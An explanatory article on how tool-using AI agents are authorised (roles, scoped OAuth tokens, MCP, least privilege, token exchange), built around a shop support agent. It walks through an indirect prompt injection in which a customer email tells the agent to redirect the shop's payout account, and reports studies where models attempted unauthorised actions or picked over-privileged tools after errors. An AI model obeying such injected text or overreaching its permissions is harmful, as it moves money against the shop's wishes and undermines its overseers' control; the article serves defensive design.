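# How AI agents are authorised to use tools: roles, scopes and callbacks compared with asking the user each time

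## What has to be decided when an agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model produces only text, so it needs tools to affect anything outside the conversation. Tools are functions that a developer has written and described to the model, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. Authorisation is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action, and for an agent it is largely a decision about which tool calls run. An organisation can decide this in advance by giving the agent a role (a named set of permissions) or an access token that covers only certain kinds of action. Alternatively, code can decide when the call is made, or the software can pause and ask a person each time.

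The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only looking things up.

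The example throughout is a support agent for an online shop. It has four tools: `read_email`, `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `change_payout_account`, which sets the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Each morning, a staff member asks the agent to deal with customers' overnight emails.

### One tool call, step by step

The model learns about a tool from a short definition. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definition contains a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema (a formal list of the arguments and their types). The schema for `issue_refund` might require an order number and an amount. Suppose the agent has read an email about a broken kettle and looked up the order. The refund then goes as follows.

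1. The shop's program sends the model the task, the conversation so far and the tool definitions.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names `issue_refund` and gives values for its arguments: order 1042, 40 pounds.
3. The program reads the name and the values and runs the matching function, which contacts the shop's payment company.
4. The program sends the outcome back to the model, labelled with the identifier of the call.
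5. The model makes another call or writes its final answer.

One response can contain several calls at once, and the cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps asking for tools.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's schema and the result of the call, but never the code that runs in between. Any effect on the world happens in step 3, in ordinary software. Until then the refund is a piece of data, and the program that holds it can run it, change it, refuse it or hold it for a person to decide. Security engineers call a place where software can stop a request an enforcement point, and for an agent it has to be outside the model.

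With some tools, the developer has no such place. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished. The developer decides whether to enable the tool, and the provider's software handles step 3.

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), two organisations can each have an enforcement point for the same call. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) separates the host, the application that contains the model, from the servers that offer tools. It makes the host responsible for security policies, consent and the user's authorisation decisions. The protocol's tools specification also requires servers to implement their own access controls. If the payment company runs an MCP server, both the shop's program and that server can reject the refund for order 1042.

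### The parties and their authority

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to a tool call in five layers. In the shop, the first layer is the user, the member of staff who sets the task. The second is the deploying organisation, the shop as a business, which chose the tools, wrote the policies and supplied the credentials. The third is the agent. The fourth is any sub-agents it starts, such as one that only looks up orders. The fifth is the tool servers of the mail provider and the payment company.

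The user and the organisation can disagree. An employee may ask for something that the shop's policy forbids, and the shop may have given the agent tools that this employee has no right to use. Authority should also narrow at each handover, which is called attenuation. For example, the sub-agent that looks up orders does not need the power to refund them. Customers are not part of this chain of authority. They have given the agent no task and have no authority over the shop's money, and their words reach the model only as the output of `read_email`.

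*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, still supplies much of the vocabulary of computer security. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. It also distinguishes authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants that principal access to something. People often treat these as one step. In the tutorial's example, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but may lack the right to print a flight's passenger list. A password can verify the reservation agent's identity without granting that right.

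The shop has the same problem. The payment company can verify that a request comes from the shop's agent and carries a valid token, but it can't tell from this whether anyone with the right to authorise a refund wanted this one, for this order, today. The model's choice of a tool doesn't settle the matter either. Surapani and colleagues regard language models as unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a system should use the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision but make the decision outside the model.

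### An email that contains an instruction

An email in the shop's inbox includes text telling the agent to change the payout account to one that the sender controls. When the agent calls `read_email`, as its task requires, the text enters the same conversation as the employee's request. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it next calls `change_payout_account` with the sender's account number. Text in content the agent reads that the model treats as instructions is called prompt injection. It is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker leaves the text where the agent will find it, rather than giving it to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing chat and code-completion engines, and showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other services.

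In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is quite possible nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, even with better models. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database executes text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training a model to favour its user's instructions and marking outside text as data can help, but neither creates that separation inside the model. David C advises designers to put their effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

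*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models on tasks in which outside content contained a request for an unauthorised action. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind suited to high volumes of traffic, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. One flagship never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models always did. In a separate replica of a payment assistant, two cheap models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. The tests ran in a sandbox where no money could move, so they are weak evidence of how often shops lose money, but they show that the choice of model changes the risk a great deal. A shop that picks a cheap model to handle its email is choosing from the group that attempted unauthorised actions more often. A model that never attempted the action in a fixed set of tests might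 still do so if an attacker keeps trying.

### The confused deputy

The problem in the shop is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the records.

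Every part had worked as its author intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. In the shop, a stranger supplies the account number, the shop supplies the power to change the account, and the tool call combines the two.

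Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing records without already having one. Agents can use part of this idea. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the order number is on record, for example, code should insert it, and the refund function should not ask the model for it. OpenAI's stated purpose is to reduce the model's work, but the practice also protects the shop, because an email can't alter a value that the model never supplies. It doesn't help when the agent has to work out the value, such as how much to refund for a kettle that arrived with a broken lid. The analogy with the compiler also weakens here, because engineers could change the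 compiler to keep its two authorities separate, whereas David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

### Two principles from 1975

Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents, so it applies even to an agent that nobody is attacking. Under this principle, the shop should ask whether its support agent needs the fourth tool, `change_payout_account`. A business rarely changes its payout account, and never because a customer wrote in. Without the tool, the agent can't change the account in response to the malicious email, however the model interprets it.

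David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Customers cannot change payout accounts, so an agent reading their email should not be able to either. The rule is harder to apply to refunds, because customers cannot issue those to themselves. Read strictly, it would also take away `issue_refund`, the tool the shop deployed the agent to use. When the task requires acting on a stranger's request, removing tools is not enough, and something has to examine the individual refund.

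Saltzer and Schroeder state the principle of complete mediation as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They add that a system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check deserves suspicion, because the authority may have changed since. An agent's fortieth refund of the morning therefore needs its own check, even if the first was proper. Model Context Protocol applies the same idea to identifiers that tools return for later use, such as a shopping basket number. The server should check the caller's right to the identifier on every call, because the identifier is only a name.

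### Three questions about one call

Taken together, these principles split the decision about a tool call into parts that different mechanisms answer.

One part is tool exposure, which determines the tools the agent can see and call at all. The shop settles this before the agent reads any email. Mellafe Zuvic calls it capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorisation, the decision whether a particular call, with its particular values, may run. Schema checks are not enough for that decision. They catch a refund amount made of letters, but they don't catch the attacker's account number, because it has the same form as the shop's own. If a program checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, the model in effect supplies both the action and the permission for it. Mellafe Zuvic found this to be the default in all three agent toolkits he audited.

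The remaining question is whether the user wants the action now. An agent may be entitled to make refunds, and a refund of 40 pounds for order 1042 may fall within every limit the shop has set, but the employee may have meant to send a new kettle instead. Surapani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way people give instructions. Someone who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal but not the permitted operations, recipients or time limits, so a program has little to check the agent's actions against. An action beyond what the task required or authorised is called overreach, and it can happen without an attacker. The user's consent also cannot replace authorisation, because an employee may want the payout account changed when only the shop's owner has the right to change it.

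Roles mainly control tool exposure, since a role's permissions determine which tools an agent receives. Scopes, the labels inside an access token that specify which kinds of action it permits, control much the same thing at the tool's server. A token with the scope `refunds:write` permits refunds in general, whatever the order or amount. Callbacks, developer code that the framework runs at a tool call, can decide per-call authorisation because they receive the argument values. Asking the user to approve each operation mainly establishes whether they want the action now. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the arguments before sending them. Even so, an employee who sees a request to change the payout account number may know at once if nobody asked for the change, but if the owner did ask, the employee may be unable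 to tell whether the number is right.

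## How do roles determine which tools an agent gets?

A role is a named set of permissions that an organisation assigns together to people or programs. Without roles, a shop would have to list what each employee and each agent may do, and revise the lists whenever someone joined, left or changed jobs. If it uses roles, it decides once what customer support may do and records which employees and agents have that role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed this arrangement for businesses and civilian government, where they thought it inappropriate to rely mainly on individual users to decide who may open what.

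### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines a base model with four sets, which are users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). The user assignment relation, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles. The permission assignment relation, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles. A user can hold several roles and several users can share one, but users get permissions only through their roles.

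A session is a period of work in which one user activates some or all of their roles. The active roles satisfy roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}, and the session's permissions are the union of the permissions that PA gives to those roles. A user with a powerful role can therefore leave it inactive until a task requires it. Sandhu and colleagues wrote mainly about human users, but noted that the term "user" could also cover "intelligent autonomous agents".

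*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines a permission as approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. It adds optional components to the base model, including role hierarchies, in which a senior role acquires the permissions of the roles below it. Another component, static separation of duty, prevents any user from holding n or more roles from a given set, such as the roles for requesting and approving a payment. Dynamic separation of duty lets a user hold all the roles in the set but not activate n or more of them in one session. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says an American standards committee adopted the role-based model as an industry standard in 2004.

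A role can give an agent both `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`, but it can't require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. Sandhu and colleagues left rules about the sequence of operations to other controls on top of roles.

### From a role to a list of tools

For an agent, a permission is in practice the right to call a particular tool. The shop might define three roles:

| Role | `read_email` | `look_up_order` | `issue_refund` | `change_payout_account` |
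|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order enquiries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Customer support | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Owner | yes | yes | no | yes |

The owner cannot issue refunds because the shop assigns its two ways of moving money to different roles. The agent has the customer support role.

The shop's program first uses the role when it prepares a request to the model. It includes the definitions of the three permitted tools and leaves out `change_payout_account`. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that works this way. That system also has a permission boundary, which limits what an agent can do whatever roles it inherits. Filtering helps even when nobody is attacking the agent. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that unnecessary tools give the model more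 ways to choose wrongly.

The role matters again when the model calls a tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places a gateway between agents and tool servers. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and session details to a policy engine, a separate program that checks the call against the organisation's rules. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) proposes a similar check against a table of roles, in which the owner has every tool, other users have read-only tools, and other agents have only communication tools.

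Without this second check, hiding a tool is weak protection, because the model can still call a tool that isn't on its list, perhaps using a name that it read in an email or guessed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that in 96 of 544 test scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, called tools that didn't exist. If such a name matches a hidden tool and the server runs every call it receives, the tool will run despite the filter.

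OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in `mcp-server-kubernetes`, a server through which agents manage clusters of computers. The server's documentation presented three settings, including a read-only mode, as access controls. Before version 3.6.0, the server applied these settings when a client asked for the list of tools but not when a client called one, so anyone with access who knew a tool's name could run it. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

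Telling the model which tools it may use is weaker still. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares enforcement by a proxy with a system prompt that lists the authorised tools and describes any other call as a security violation. With the prompt alone, every tool still works, so the restriction holds only if the model follows the prompt.

### Whose role counts?

The agent and the person who gives it a task each have a role. Which tool calls run can depend on whether the agent acts under its own identity, the user's, or a mixture. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft says teams often leave this undecided.

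Suppose the owner, not a member of the support staff, asks the agent to deal with the overnight email. The inbox contains the complaint about the kettle and the message with instructions to change the payout account.

| Whose permissions apply | Refund for order 1042 | Change of payout account |
|---|---|---|
| The user's (owner) | refused | allowed |
| The agent's own (customer support) | allowed | refused |
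| Only those that both have | refused | refused |

If the agent acts under the user's role, it reads strangers' emails with the owner's authority, and the malicious email can succeed. Using the agent's own role prevents that, but it lets the owner obtain a refund that the shop's separation of duties forbids. A trainee with only the order enquiries role could get refunds in the same way, with the agent as a confused deputy. Using the intersection of the two roles, which allows only what both permit, prevents all of these problems. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) provides a basis for this rule by requiring a system to check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it, which is often carried in an access token.

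The drawback of the intersection is that it can only remove permissions. The owner's agent can read the complaint about the kettle but can't act on it until someone in support makes the request. A job that starts at 3 a.m. with no user present also has no second role to compare. Ibrahim and Li require agents to act only under a user's delegation, so someone must delegate authority for that job beforehand.

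### Attributes and relationships

Organisations can also decide access without a fixed role. Attribute-based access control uses properties of the request, such as the user's department, the type of tool, the time or the amount. *AgentGuard* (2026) is a framework of this kind, in which a client reports each tool call to a server and enforces the server's decision. Relationship-based access control uses recorded links between people and things, such as a person's ownership of a document, which may allow them to edit it. The shop could give permission for refunds to everyone in customer support (a role), to support staff during opening hours (attributes), or to the employee responsible for that customer (a relationship). The methods overlap, and Ibrahim and Li note that a relationship-based system can represent roles as groups and many attribute rules as conditions on the links.

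### Jobs and tasks

The main objection to roles is that they describe jobs, while agents perform tasks. Cisco, which promotes task-based access control as an addition to roles, illustrates this with an agent that orders a laptop for a new employee. With the employee's role, the agent cannot see the budget or use the purchasing system, so it stops at the first step. With the finance manager's role, it can order the laptop, but it can also read payroll data, confidential forecasts and vendor contracts. The intersection rule does not solve this problem, because intersecting the employee's role with another cannot add permissions.

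Microsoft recommends designing roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket" or read-only knowledge retrieval, rather than around teams. The agent has a minimal role most of the time. It receives a more powerful one only for a workflow that needs it, and the system automatically withdraws that role afterwards. Microsoft also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and says each downstream service should check the role again on every call. It describes how deployments go wrong without such limits. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants wide write access instead of redesigning the role.

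This fits the 1996 model, which already had sessions and roles that users could switch on and off, but it matters who switches them on. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the agent begins with a catalogue of roles, learns the one its task needs, and can learn a second if the subject changes. A router blocks calls outside the roles the agent has learned. But if the model can freely choose a powerful role from the catalogue, instructions in an email that can cause it to make a call can also cause it to take the role first. A rule or a person outside the model therefore needs to decide when to grant temporary elevation.

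### Finding roles by experiment

Someone still has to decide which tools each task needs. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) tests this by running the agent in a sandbox with some of the tools withheld and recording whether the agent completes the task. The sandbox returns to its starting state before each run. A tool's necessity is the probability of success with it minus the probability without it, while the rest of the tool set stays the same.

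One agent had 47 tools and the task of finding a failed software release in the logs and filing a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool that read cloud files, and to 8% without the tool that created reports. Removing the command terminal made no clear difference. The agent had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of earlier runs, but without it the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage. A method that builds roles from records of past use would have kept the terminal, even though the agent could do the task without it.

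Testing every combination of tools would take too long, so PRISM makes 512 runs per benchmark and trains a model to predict the outcomes of untested combinations. It then groups tasks into an average of 6.7 roles and searches for tool sets that limit what an attacker can do while keeping the tasks feasible. A router assigns a role from the task description alone, before the agent calls any tool. When the router has low confidence, it grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user must confirm the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

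Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. They measured its "blast radius", the largest share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after compromising one available tool. They compared PRISM with role mining, which derives roles from past calls, and with Progent, which enforces written policies on tool calls.

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | Reachable damage |
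|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Role mining | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

The 1.2-point difference in completed tasks between PRISM and full access was not statistically significant. In 486 prompt injection cases, the agent carried out a high-risk action 58.2% of the time with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies themselves, so a specialist might have narrowed the gap between Progent and PRISM.

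These are strong results for removing tools that a task doesn't need, but they show less about the tools it does need. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that required write access. In the shop, PRISM would probably remove `change_payout_account` from the email task but keep `issue_refund`, so a dishonest customer could still try to get a refund. The damage measure also counts tools rather than money, so it would weight these two equally. All three benchmarks are simulations, and the four models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by late-2026 standards. The roles also depend on the shop's tasks staying much the same.

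### When the agent chooses a more powerful tool than it needs

A role limits which tools an agent can call, but the model still chooses among them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three with wider powers, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks. Each ordinary tool failed on the first attempt with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

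Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool much more often after errors, doing so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The agents overreached without any attacker involved.

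Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a test of harmful tasks, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, though Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios after its rate fell.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose granting agents extra permissions temporarily and charging them to a budget. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner, but certain combinations are forbidden however much budget it has. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and it uses up budget for every minute the agent holds it. The budget refills over time. The agent sees how much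 budget each option would use and can return a permission early to save some. A separate program issues and withdraws the credentials, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), summed over the agent's extra permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has accumulated. The main forbidden combination has three parts: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 with one part and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third.

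In a worked example, a coding agent that has seen untrusted input is charged 1.5 units a minute to read a public project's code. Adding write access raises the multiplier to 3 and the charge to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, requests write access only when it has a fix, and then returns both permissions uses 93 units. Taking both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240.

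In the shop, customer email is untrusted input, order records may contain personal data, and a refund changes something. If the shop labels its tools this way, the ceiling will block ordinary refunds as well as the attack. The labels last for the whole session, so giving up access to the order records doesn't help. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such rules obstruct legitimate work, and suggest either an exception that the owner approves each time or a second session that receives only cleaned-up input.

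The budget firmly limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over time, as long as the agent can reach tools only through the program that issues credentials. It doesn't limit harm in the same way, because an agent needs only a moment to redirect the shop's takings. The scheme is still a proposal, and its example comes from a short simulation with illustrative settings.

Parkinson and colleagues have since tested one part of it. They reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. On Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of early over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Much of this drop was delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool therefore rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%.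 When the researchers also instructed the model to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level, that share reached 51.1%. Notes about response times, used as a control, did not reduce early over-privileged choices on any of the models.

Labels and instructions are easy to add, and they help when an agent needs both narrow and broad tools. But no task in these scenarios needed a powerful tool, so a role that excluded powerful tools, enforced by a check at each call, would have prevented all the models' over-privileged choices.

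## How do scoped tokens limit an agent?

A role can keep `change_payout_account` off the agent's list of tools, but the shop's own program maintains that list. The payment company, which would carry out the change, instead checks the scopes, such as `refunds:write`, in the access token that the program sends with each request. If the shop's filter fails, or a thief copies the token and bypasses the shop's program, the payment company can still refuse any action outside those scopes.

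Most such tokens come from OAuth, a family of internet standards that lets people give a program limited access to their account without revealing their password. OAuth involves four parties. The user has rights over the account. The client is the program that requests access, here the shop's agent software. The resource server holds the account and acts on it, here the payment company's MCP server. The authorization server logs the user in, asks for consent and issues tokens. The payment company might run the authorization server itself or use a separate login service.

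### How the agent's program gets a token

MCP's current rules date from its revision of 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists six changes that bring its authorisation closer to how companies already use OAuth. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, notes that the changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the authorisation sequence, which goes as follows for the support agent.

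1. The agent's program sends the payment company's server a request without a token. The server refuses with the HTTP status code 401. Its reply gives the address of a metadata document and should also name the scopes the program needs.
2. The program fetches that document, which identifies the authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send its requests.
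3. The program needs an identifier. The payment company may have assigned one in advance, or the program can use a web address where it publishes a description of itself. Automatic registration, an older method, remains only for compatibility.
4. The program invents a secret and opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. The request contains a scrambled form of the secret, the scopes the program wants, and the address of the one MCP server where it will use the token.
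5. The employee logs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a temporary code and, in most cases, its own identity. The program compares this identity with the one it recorded beforehand, which stops a dishonest authorization server from collecting a code that an honest one issued.
6. The program sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
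7. The program attaches the token to every later request. Each time, the server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

Step 7 puts the principle of complete mediation into practice. Because each token works at only one server, the mail provider can't use the token it receives from the agent to move money at the payment company. The Model Context Protocol also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. If servers did this, the second service could log a request under the wrong party's name, and a thief with a stolen token could use the first server as a relay.

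The protocol makes authorisation optional, but servers reached over HTTP should follow these rules if they support it. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should not follow them. They take credentials from their environment, such as an API key in a settings variable, and that key has whatever permissions its creator gave it. If the shop runs its payment tools on a laptop with a full-access key, no consent page appears and no scope limits the agent's access to the payout account.

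Over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication, according to a survey by Zhou and colleagues cited in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026). Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### What the token contains

OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens, and clients should not try to read them. A common format is the JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives a decoded example. Similarly, the support agent's token for the payment company might contain the following.

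| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://login.payco.example` | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `sam@shop.example` | The employee for whom the agent acts |
| `aud` | `https://mcp.payco.example` | The server that may accept the token |
| `client_id` | `https://shop.example/agent.json` | The program that requested the token |
| `scope` | `payments:read refunds:write` | The kinds of action it permits |
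| `iat` | 08:00 | When the server issued it |
| `exp` | 08:45 | When it expires |
| `auth_time` | 07:59 | When Sam last logged in |
| `acr` | `password-and-code` | How Sam logged in |
| `jti` | `tok-58213` | The token's own identifier |

A real token stores the times as seconds since the start of 1970. The signature lets the payment company detect any alteration, so neither the agent nor an attacker can add a scope. This token has no `payouts:write` scope, so the company will refuse to change the payout account, however persuasive the malicious email was. Because the token identifies both Sam and the agent's program, the company can also check the permissions of each, as the intersection rule for roles requires. But the token does not record order 1042, the 40 pounds, or what Sam asked the agent to do this morning.

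### Which scopes should the program request?

Under MCP's rules, the program requests the scopes that the server named in its first refusal, or every scope on the server's published list if the refusal named none. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client has too little information about each service to choose, so the user and the authorization server should decide. The published list should therefore contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If the payment company lists `payouts:write` there, an agent that only makes refunds will request it anyway, and Sam will probably grant it with the rest.

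A program could work out the smallest set of scopes that its tools need. This can be difficult because services often accept several scopes for the same operation. Google publishes the accepted scopes for every method of 517 programming interfaces, and any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough to call it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Google leaves the choice of scope to the developer.

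MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, is designed to choose an agent's scopes automatically. It first orders scopes by containment, so that one scope ranks below another if the second permits everything the first does. Where this ordering leaves more than one option, MiniScope assigns weights and solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. A basic version minimises Σ c(s)·x(s), where c(s) is the weight of scope s, and x(s) is 1 if the agent receives that scope and 0 if not. For every method the agent needs, at least one scope that the method accepts must have x(s) = 1.

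When neither of two scopes contains the other, the result depends on the cost model. Suppose one scope permits refunds on all orders, and another permits refunds and address changes but only on last month's orders. Either is enough to refund the kettle, so someone has to judge whether old orders or customers' addresses matter more and build that judgement into the cost model. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. The calculation also takes the list of necessary tools as given, a part of the problem that PRISM addressed by experiment.

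### When the token's scopes are too narrow

An agent can start with few scopes and request others when it needs them. Suppose Sam's token had only `payments:read`. When the agent calls `issue_refund`, the server returns a 403 status code with the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope, `refunds:write`. The program adds this to the scopes it requested earlier, sends the employee through authorisation again and retries the refund. This is called step-up authorisation in the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol, clients should limit retries, and servers should list all the missing scopes at once so that users don't see several consent pages for one operation.

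If the agent starts with few scopes, a token stolen early in the session gives a thief less access. But each time the program requests new scopes, it also requests the old ones, to keep permissions it may need later. The agent's authority therefore tends to grow during a session. The procedure doesn't remove `refunds:write` once the refunds are finished, whereas the leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose would expire.

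If the malicious email leads the model to call `change_payout_account`, the server rejects the call because the token lacks `payouts:write`. A program that follows the usual steps then opens a consent page asking Sam to grant that scope. The page describes a kind of access and doesn't have to show the account number in the call. If Sam agrees to get on with the morning's work, the retried call succeeds, and so will other payout changes while the token is valid. The specification allows clients to handle the error in other ways, so the shop can avoid this by configuring its program never to request `payouts:write`. The authorization server can also refuse to grant that scope to anyone except the owner.

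### Passing authority to a sub-agent

If the support agent gives a copy of its main token to a sub-agent that only needs to look up payments, the sub-agent can also issue refunds. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can present its existing token to the authorization server and request a new one, specifying the service where it will use the token and the scopes it wants. The new token can be very short-lived, lasting one minute in the standard's example.

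The exchange can produce two kinds of token. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Sam, so the receiving service can't distinguish the sub-agent from Sam. With delegation, the token names Sam as its subject but adds a field called `act`, short for actor, that identifies the sub-agent. Delegation suits agents better because a log can then show which software made the request.

If the sub-agent passes the task on again, the authorization server can nest one `act` field inside another to record the whole chain. However, Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, with earlier actors included only for information. A payment company that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that a suspicious agent appears earlier in the chain.

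The standard lets a program request a narrower token but leaves each deployment to ensure that the exchange reduces authority. A poorly configured authorization server could therefore give the sub-agent as much power as its parent. Each deployment must also handle the cancellation of related tokens, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the shop discovers an attack and cancels the agent's token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, reports that there is not yet a consistent way to record who acts for whom across different types of token, and proposes one.

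Two other token designs, macaroons and Biscuit, let anyone who holds a token attenuate it by adding conditions that nobody can remove. The support agent could add "read only" and "order 1042 only" before passing its token to the sub-agent. If a malicious email then takes control of the sub-agent, the payment company will reject a refund because the token is read-only. Conditions can also limit amounts, for example to a maximum of 100 pounds, which makes them more precise than ordinary scopes.

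### Tying a token to its holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If one leaks into a log file, a thief can use it until it expires. A holder-bound token works only with a cryptographic key that belongs to the rightful holder. The program proves that it has the key either while setting up the encrypted connection (mutual TLS) or by attaching a signed proof to the request (a standard called DPoP).

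This protects against theft but does little against prompt injection, because when the malicious email misleads the support agent, the agent's own program makes the call with the right token and key.

### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these techniques in a program they call a broker, and tested it on the assumption that the attacker controls everything the model writes. Each agent has a workload identity, a cryptographic credential that establishes which running program it is. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that permits only the sub-task and works only with the second agent's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which verifies the token and its conditions without consulting a model, and records the chain of delegation. Cancelling a token also cancels the tokens derived from it, which ordinary token exchange does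 not guarantee.

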